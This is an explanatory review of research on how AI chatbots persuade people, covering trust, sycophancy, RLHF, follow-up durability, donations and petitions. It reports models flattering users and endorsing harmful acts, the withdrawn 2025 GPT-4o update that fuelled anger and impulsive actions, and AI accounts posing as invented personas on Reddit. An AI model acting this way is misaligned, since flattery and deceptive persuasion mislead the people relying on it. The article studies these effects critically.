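Relevance most likely explains the difference between the two experiments. Someone's age and attitude to risk affect which stock suits them, so mentioning these facts can give the person a better reason to choose it. A hobby has no bearing on how much a city should spend on flood protection. Yazan and colleagues cite research that fits this explanation. In two of three tasks, people agreed with AI advice more often when its explanations matched their own criteria for the decision. Relevance may also explain why profiles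 added so little in political conversations.

### When trust and acceptance move separately

Trust can also change while behaviour stays the same. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier experiments that varied an AI system's personality or communication style. In one about charitable giving, the AI's personality affected how trustworthy and competent people thought it was, but not how much they donated. In another, people preferred a system whose style matched their own personality, but it didn't persuade them more. A dominant style persuaded people more, although they liked it less.

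*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that reveals a model's manipulative tactics to users. People who saw the disclosures rated the advice as more biased and the model as less trustworthy, but their stated intention to rely on the advice changed less. People can apparently think worse of an adviser and still find its advice useful, perhaps because they have no better advice.

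Trust probably still matters for some decisions. A patient who thinks a chatbot makes up medical facts is unlikely to follow its advice on a drug dose. But in these experiments, people could judge the arguments directly and had little to lose by being wrong. Trust may matter more when someone has to act on an answer they can't check.

### The case that feeling understood helps persuade

Feeling understood may make people less defensive and more willing to explain why they hold a view, which is a better argument for its importance than the argument that it raises trust. When people explain themselves, the model can answer their real reasons instead of common ones. In conversations about conspiracy theories, models argued against the particular evidence each person had given, and belief fell substantially. People who expected ridicule might never have given that evidence.

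Some evidence also links warmth to persuasion and acceptance. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people who found a persuasive chatbot warmer were more likely to donate to charity, and another in which warmth made people more willing to accept an AI's answers when they were uncertain. In the first study, generous people may simply have rated the chatbot more favorably. The second suggests that warmth could matter most when people have little other basis for judging an answer.

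People who feel understood may tell a model more, which it could then use to persuade them. The flood experiment couldn't have detected this effect, because its assistant used the same counterarguments whatever people told it. Its results do count against the idea that a friendly manner is persuasive in itself.

Other experiments did let models respond to what people said. In these, motivational interviewing and deep canvassing, which both rely on encouraging people to talk, were no more persuasive than direct argument. Attentive listening also didn't make video conversations between people more persuasive. These tests had limits, but if feeling understood were a strong cause of political persuasion, at least one of these methods should have shown a clear advantage.

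Any effect through trust is likely to be small as well. Suppose that greater cognitive empathy raises competent trust by 0.5 points, and that the association in the flood experiment is entirely causal. The extra persuasion would be

0.5 × 3.48 = 1.7 points

on a 100-point scale. Both assumptions are generous, since perceived competence may explain the rise in trust, and being persuaded may have raised people's trust ratings. The calculation also combines different trust scales. Even so, the result is much smaller than the 11.5-point fall in confidence after talking with the plain assistant.

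The evidence therefore suggests that, on factual questions and public policy, trust and acceptance depend more on what the model says and how capable it seems than on how understood people feel. Emotional support is different because feeling understood is part of what people want from the conversation, so a reply can succeed without changing their minds. According to USC, people felt more hope and less distress after receiving the AI replies in Yin and her colleagues' study.

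Advice on personal problems lies between the two. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner needs both comfort and a fair judgement of the situation. Kadambi and colleagues' participants generally felt closer to the chatbot when discussing relationships or lifestyle than when discussing history or biology, but they didn't trust it more. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice.

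Feeling understood could plausibly raise trust and acceptance most when people seek personal advice, because the adviser knows only one side of the story and there is often no fact to look up. In these conversations, a reply can also easily go from validating someone's feelings to approving of their conduct. To isolate the effect of feeling understood, researchers would have to give people the same advice about a real problem, randomly vary how well the rest of the reply reflected their situation, and then find out what they did.

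## What happens when a model agrees with the user

People who discuss a personal conflict with a model that takes their side become more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trust that model slightly more and are more willing to use it again. Because developers train models partly on users' ratings, this preference can make later models more agreeable. But agreement is sometimes the right response. The best-known experiments also compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much effect approval has by itself.

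In most of the experiments described so far, a model argued against what people thought. Sycophancy instead strengthens a view the user already holds. It is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or a fair judgement warrant. Changing a view and strengthening one can be hard to separate, as with the highly rated model that promoted conspiracy theories people already half believed.

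### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models, endorsed what users had done or planned to do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026).

| Material | Number | Actions models endorsed | Actions people endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
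| Forum posts whose writers readers had judged in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions | 6,560 | 47% | Not measured |

The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did (48% in the main text). The paper's chart shows this as a difference in percentage points from the human rate of 39%, so the models' rate was about 87% (39 + 48). If the figure were a relative increase, the models' rate would be about 58%.

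The posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. The human rate is 0% because the researchers selected only posts where the vote went against the writer. The harmful statements included a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submit it.

For the advice requests and harmful statements, the rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed the action nor clearly declined to. The typical model gave a clear reply to only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. If it endorsed 47% of those, it endorsed about a tenth of all the statements:

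0.47 × 1,432 / 6,560 = 10%

That is still a lot of encouragement for forgery and similar acts, but it is much less than "47% of harmful statements" suggests.

### Approval, disapproval and willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from forum posts. Other forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a model that the researchers had instructed to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

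Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how ratings differed after approval and after disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of the reply varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
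| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew much more about these than a model could tell them and had often already made up their minds. In letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the model disapproved, compared with 50% after it approved. This may be partly because the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

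None of the experiments had a neutral reply for comparison. The table would look the same if approval had no effect and disapproval made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral replies as mild approval, which made a neutral condition hard to design.

A later project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did use a neutral assistant, with a second model call to remove any approving language from its replies. In one of the project's experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from feeling in the right, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that some of the difference in the table came from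 disapproval.

### Trust rises, but tone and source make little difference to judgement

People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They reported 6% to 8% more trust in the model's ability and 6% to 9% more in its integrity. They were also 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. In the chats about real conflicts, trust rose by just under half a point on the seven-point scale.

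In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote half the replies in a warm, human-like tone and half in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Approval raised perceived integrity by 0.57 points less when the tone was warm, though this result was only just statistically significant. People may find praise less sincere when it is very friendly.

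In the second experiment, people read identical replies but were told that either an AI or another person had written them. They trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more when told it was a person, but the label had no detectable effect on how they judged the conflict. Approval raised trust by only 0.68 points but changed their judgement substantially, so it is unlikely to work mainly by raising trust. A more direct explanation is that approval supports a conclusion people already wanted to reach.

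Approval had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often called the approving model "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their view. Some may have said this because they liked the verdict. Still, someone who believes a model is impartial has more reason to treat its agreement as confirmation.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 American adults over three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the person was considering something that might be unwise, so that unquestioning approval could do harm.

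People liked the sycophantic assistant best in the moment. They felt more understood, felt better afterwards, found the conversations more helpful, and were more inclined to act on the advice than people who used either of the other versions. They weren't more certain of their views than people who used the neutral version. Of these ratings, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks, even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations.

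The effects on how people saw friends and family were small. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made them expect that a friend, partner or relative would need more effort to understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt less need to talk about the problem further (0.26). After three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they didn't spend less time with others.

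The researchers describe this as a reduction in satisfaction, but the neutral assistant might have raised satisfaction instead. A comparison with the group without AI can't show which happened, because that group answered only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction figures come from surveys during the three weeks. The satisfaction measure was also exploratory, so the finding needs replication.

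People who used the neutral assistant felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points, mostly because people rated the AI higher. Both groups felt about equally understood by other people. People who used the sycophantic assistant were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and this difference was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

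Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 59% of that last change to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards. These figures add up to 141% because the ratings overlap, so they can't show how much feeling understood mattered by itself.

In the project's final experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood may therefore affect which assistant people return to more than it affects whether they believe a particular argument.

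### When agreement is the right answer

A model that endorses 87% of the actions described in requests for advice may be right about many of them. People often ask whether to do something sensible, and some blame themselves for things that weren't their fault. Someone who feels guilty about leaving a violent partner needs to hear that leaving was reasonable, which they wouldn't hear from a model that disagreed by default.

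Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as a fault only when a claim calls for correction or qualification. They first label each claim, for instance as valid, refuted, disputed among experts or a matter of personal experience. They also count strongly challenging a valid claim as a mistake. This is a better measure than the overall rate of agreement, although a model does most of the grading. Its grades matched those of human graders on about 92% of test items.

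Forum verdicts are an imperfect substitute for such labels. The voters are a self-selected group with their own norms, they have read only one side of the story, and the majority can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used paid online workers' judgements as the standard, so the forum's peculiarities are less likely to explain the models' high rate. But those workers also knew only one side of the story.

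The chats about real conflicts have a more serious problem, because nobody had established who was at fault. The disapproving model may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The experiment shows that a model can change how people judge their own conduct, but it doesn't show that approval made their judgement worse.

Approval that doesn't depend on what the person did is still hard to defend. If a model gives the same verdict to the person who was hurt and the person who hurt them, neither learns anything from it. Such approval also isn't necessary for comfort, since a reply can recognise someone's hurt without endorsing their behaviour. In the three-week study, the sycophantic assistant did no more for people's emotional well-being than the neutral and challenging ones.

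### Training a model to sound warm

A friendly tone made little difference to readers' judgements when researchers held the content fixed, but training a model to be friendly can change the content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared the trained models with the original versions on questions with known answers.

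The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on every task, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better guide to ordinary questions. When the user's message expressed sadness, the difference grew to 11.9 points.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals on these questions. Without a stated belief or emotion, the comparable difference was 6.8 points, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra deference to the user's belief, and the rest reflects a general loss of accuracy.

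Training alone doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. The warm models kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

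Ibrahim and colleagues included validating language in their definition of warmth, so the training may have taught models to approve of what users said as well as to sound friendly. Training a model on examples of kind disagreement might produce a different result, and the researchers suggest trying this.

### From users' ratings to a more agreeable model

Developers also train models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a modest preference for agreement can grow during this training.

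First, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to give each reply a score r that reproduces those choices. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user states something false, and raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the user 60% of the time. The agreeing reply then gets a score that is higher by

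ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce replies with high scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × r)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41β), or about 1.5^β.

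Suppose the model originally agreed with 30% of false claims, which is odds of 0.43. With β = 1, the odds become 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64, and the model agrees 39% of the time. With β = 4, they become 0.43 × 1.5⁴ = 2.2, and it agrees 68% of the time. The raters' preference is 60% in both cases. If the model had never agreed with false claims, its odds would start at zero and the training would not raise them.

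Real replies vary in score, so the average difference doesn't always determine whether agreement rises. Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can matter more than many mediocre ones. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common and changed models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop agreement from rising.

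It is less clear whether raters prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three public collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, close to the rate in the invented example. But many of these comparisons involved valid claims, so agreeing was correct.

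The collections differed most when users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, it lost more often than it won, by 2.3 points. The preference for agreement therefore depends on who gives the ratings and what the developer asks them to judge, so developers can reduce it by collecting different data.

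Developers increasingly use models as raters too, and well-meant instructions to those raters can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for 20 desirable values, and the criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with criteria that emphasised the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

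### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

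OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI's published specification for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but that wasn't enough when the training rewarded something else.

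The episode fits the account of how ratings produce agreement, but it can't confirm that account. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. The episode is stronger evidence that user approval is a poor safeguard, since people in the trial liked a model that the company withdrew within days.

### How newer models score

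Newer models differ widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement, and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. The messages were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

Anthropic's study of ordinary use of its own product, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), reports that an automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These rates aren't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51%, because that figure comes from posts where readers had already judged the writer to be in the wrong.

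Both sources suggest that models give way under social pressure. In Anthropic's data, the rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. In the Meta tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Models may therefore be least likely to give a second opinion to the people who most need one.

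Information about the user can make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile made little difference. Profiles barely improved models' ability to change political opinions, but in this study they affected whether the model challenged the user at all. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so remembering users doesn't have to make an assistant much more sycophantic.

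Training can also reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems in which users push back or give a lot of one-sided detail. In tests on relationship advice, the new model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic notes that much else changed between the two versions, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. The tests also used conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, which may make the improvement look larger than it would in a random sample.

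## Whether effects last and reach behaviour outside the experiment

Most of a conversation's effect on political opinions fades within months, although a small part was still measurable five to ten months later. Conversations with models also affect behaviour, including whether people sign petitions and give money. It is less clear how often this happens outside paid studies, because a chatbot then has to get someone's attention first. Getting attention is a serious obstacle for a political campaign, but a much smaller one for an assistant that people already consult every day.

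### What is left weeks and months later

Few researchers follow up with their participants. The 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs did, and the reduction in belief of about 20% lasted at least two months. In the British study of 707 political positions, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month after their conversations with GPT-4o, and reported in a July 2025 preprint that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. David Rand told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Vanguard, that around half the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States. For Britain, the preprint is the better guide because its figures are more precise.

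Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. In September 2026, they invited back everyone from their experiments comparing AI with debaters and canvassers, and 2,782 people rated the policies again. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, followed people for 18 weeks after they talked with GPT-3.5 about free trade or a legal market in kidneys.

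| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Effect at first | Effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, with GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | Belief about 20% lower | About 20% |
| British policies, with GPT-4o | 1 month | Not comparable | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| American presidential candidates | 1 month | Up to 3.9 points | About a third of the effect |
| British policies, with newer models | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
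| British policies, with human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |
| Donations to charity, after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4.5 months | 21.3 pence of each £1 | Not detectable |
| Free trade and kidney markets, with GPT-3.5 | 1, 7 and 18 weeks | A shift with all four kinds of argument | Most shifts lasted a week; later, only stories still worked |

The 1.9 points left after the newer British conversations have an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so the share that survived could be anywhere from 3% to 26%. Even so, it is more than steady fading would predict. If 40% of an effect is left after one month, and the same proportion of the remainder survives each month after that, the share left after five months is

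0.4⁵ = 0.01, or 1%

Opinions therefore seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. The comparison is rough because the one-month and later figures come from different models and issues.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions last longer when people have thought the arguments through. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little time to think of objections, so its effects might have faded faster than those of human persuaders. They found no sign of faster fading. The AI's effect fell to 14% of its original size and the humans' effect fell to 5%, but the human figure is too uncertain to show that the AI's effects last longer.

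Conspiracy beliefs are the exception in the table. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the model had answered each person's own evidence, and few people would have heard a new case for the same theory in the next two months. Arguments about housing or taxes continue in the news and among friends, so people have many chances to return to their old view.

### How dropouts and repeated questions affect these figures

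Dropouts can distort a follow-up as well as the original experiment. If people who found the model irritating return to their old opinions and also skip the second survey, the effect will look more durable than it was. In the September follow-up, 2,782 of the original 4,055 participants (about 69%) returned.

Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by recalculating the first effect for only the conversations they could follow up, so the fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points compares the same people at two times. People returned at similar rates after conversations with AI and with humans, and the AI's small remaining lead held when the researchers adjusted for differences in who came back. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

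Asking the same question again can also make an effect look more durable. Someone who remembers choosing 60 on a slider after the conversation may choose 60 again a month later to be consistent. A control group doesn't remove this bias, because its members will be consistent with their own, lower answers. This bias should matter less after ten months, when few people remember their earlier answer.

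Long follow-ups also help address the concern that participants in the original experiments might just have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people would be unlikely to keep that up for months. A lasting effect of 1.9 points is good evidence that some of the change was real, but it can't show how much of the other 11 points was real.

### Four weeks of conversations

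Follow-ups after one conversation can't show what happens when people keep talking to a model. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built to study repeated conversations. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic and model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model) throughout.

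After each conversation, people rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. A companion analysis, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), reports that convictions showed "inertia", meaning that people tended to keep their original position over the four weeks.

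This is some evidence that repeated conversations don't steadily weaken people's views, but it isn't a test of repeated persuasion. The researchers added instructions telling the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and not let people change the subject, but none telling them to argue for a particular position. The chat page also encouraged people to challenge the model, for example by asking whether it was sure. There was no control group, and the final dataset includes only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered, so it probably leaves out those most bored or annoyed by the conversations.

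The ratings are also hard to interpret. In an example record from the dataset paper, a participant was 100% convinced of their initial arguments but rated the change in their opinion at 50. They may have become more certain of what they already believed, or they may not have paid much attention, since their written thoughts on the topic read like a textbook entry on climate change.

Carrillo and colleagues found that people's traits and behaviour accounted for about a third of the variation in how much change they reported. People reported more change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or enjoyed difficult thinking. The researchers measured trust before each conversation, so that conversation could not affect the answer. But agreeable people may also be more willing to tell a researcher that a conversation changed their mind. The title's claim that models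 can persuade "only" susceptible people goes well beyond this evidence.

Familiarity may affect how people see an assistant more than personal details do. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model had a profile of the user or a summary of earlier conversations, and one had neither. Over the five days, changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. But everyone talked with a model, so the study can't separate the effect of using it from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

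### Signatures and donations

In the petition experiments, British adults were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after talking with a model that urged them to than after a conversation on a neutral topic. In the second experiment, which used strategies designed to prompt action, the increase was 19.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as signing only if they completed the form on a separate website and agreed to receive updates.

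Giving information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for raising support for a petition, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques.

An exploratory analysis suggests why. Opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures rose mainly among people who already did. The model seems to have persuaded the first group and mobilised the second. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons may need only a reason to sign today, not another fact. This also helps explain why a model's effect on opinions predicted its effect on signatures so poorly.

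The donation experiment, the fourth in the series against human persuaders, compared the AI with professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, and offered them the same pay and prizes as in the experiment on opinions. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain what individual donations achieve.

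The researchers randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text conversation with the AI, with a canvasser or, in the control group, with a model that discussed something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Afterwards, everyone received a £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to the charity.

| Conversation partner | People | Extra donation compared with control | 95% interval |
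|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3 pence | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6 pence | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The AI therefore raised about 3.2 times as much extra money as the canvassers (21.3 / 6.6). The current version of the paper gives the ratio as "more than 3x", while the first version, from June 2026, gave it as nearly three times. Neither ratio is precise, because both effects depend on the same control group of only 341 people. If that group's average had been 5 pence lower, both effects would have been 5 pence larger and the ratio 2.3, while an average 5 pence higher would have made the ratio about 10. The difference of 14.7 pence between the AI and the canvassers (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is a safer figure because it doesn't depend on the control group.

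Most of that difference must have come from larger gifts. The AI raised the share of people who gave something by 6 percentage points, and even if each of these extra donors had given the whole £1, they would have added only 6 pence per participant.

People also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on empathy, strength of argument and how much it taught them, though being convinced may have raised these ratings too.

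The stakes were low, since people in the experiment were dividing a pound they had just received, whereas AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their voice and presence as they can on a doorstep. The AI was better at raising small sums by text, but this doesn't mean it would persuade someone to donate every month.

When people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Fading matters less to a charity than in an opinion study because the charity keeps the original donation, just as a petition keeps its signatures. Even an effect that lasts ten minutes can have lasting consequences if the person can act immediately.

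### Following a chatbot's advice

The UK AI Security Institute tested what people do with a chatbot's advice on their own problems, rather than whether they sign petitions or donate when a researcher asks. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

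Of those who had discussed a personal question, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. The model gave advice in the hobby conversations too, and advice such as trying a new recipe is easy to follow. The trial can't show how many people would have done the same thing without the advice. For example, someone who asks how to sleep better may already intend to go to bed earlier.

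People reported what they had done, and nobody checked their reports. Some may have misremembered, or wanted to seem consistent with what they had said on the day of the experiment.

More than 60% of people said they had followed the advice even when it was about something consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that people don't rely less on AI when more is at stake. But the trial can't measure overreliance, because nobody established which advice was wrong. It is reasonable to follow good advice about a serious problem, and very little of the advice seemed harmful. An automated check flagged 0.09% of the model's messages, and the researchers' system replaced those before anyone saw them.

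Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The gain is small, as it was for tailoring in political conversations. An exploratory analysis also linked flattery to following advice, but this may be because people who seek approval both attract more flattery and are more willing to follow the model's suggestions.

Following the advice didn't make people better off than the control group, who had discussed hobbies. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group, and by the second survey the two groups felt about the same. People who followed advice on a personal problem felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

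Longer use doesn't clearly help either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which an AI that tried to build a relationship with users temporarily improved their mood but had no lasting benefit for their well-being. So people can enjoy talking to a model and do what it suggests without being happier a few weeks later.

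### Evidence from real forums and real conversations

All of these people knew they were in a study. From late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers avoided this by secretly running AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments. Before some of these comments were written, a model guessed the original poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

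The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that the researchers had not asked users for consent and that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. They also listed some of the accounts' invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People had replied to these accounts believing the stories were real. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

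Their draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. This is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is in general. The figure was never peer reviewed, and the human comments were ordinary forum posts that may have differed from the AI comments in length, effort and timing. A delta shows only that someone publicly credited a comment, and users of this forum go there to have their views challenged. Some of the AI comments relied on invented experiences, so the deltas partly measure how persuasive those inventions were. The experiment shows that AI accounts could take part in an active forum for months without the moderators exposing them.

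In January 2026 Anthropic researchers published an observational study of everyday use. They ran an automated analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some conversations, users asked for verdicts on people in their lives, or had Claude write entire personal messages that they seemed to send unchanged. The researchers found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was higher when the topic was relationships or lifestyle. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others.

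Severe cases therefore seem to be rare, though a rate just below one in a thousand would still mean hundreds in every million conversations. Transcripts seldom show what a person did next or would have done without the conversation, so the analysis measures the potential for harm more than actual harm. The analysis also comes from the company that makes the product.

### Whether attention is the bottleneck

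In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but doubts that they will translate into much influence. Simon argues that getting people's attention and shifting views they already hold are both harder than persuading them. Experiments get people's attention by paying them to read.

The effect on a whole electorate depends on both reach and persuasiveness:

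average shift = share of people reached × effect on each of them

Suppose a chatbot moves opinions by 10 points but only 1% of voters talk to it. Across all voters, the average shift is 0.1 points. An advertisement that moves opinions by 1 point and reaches half of all voters produces an average shift of 0.5 points, five times as much. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would change little compared with getting more people to use it.

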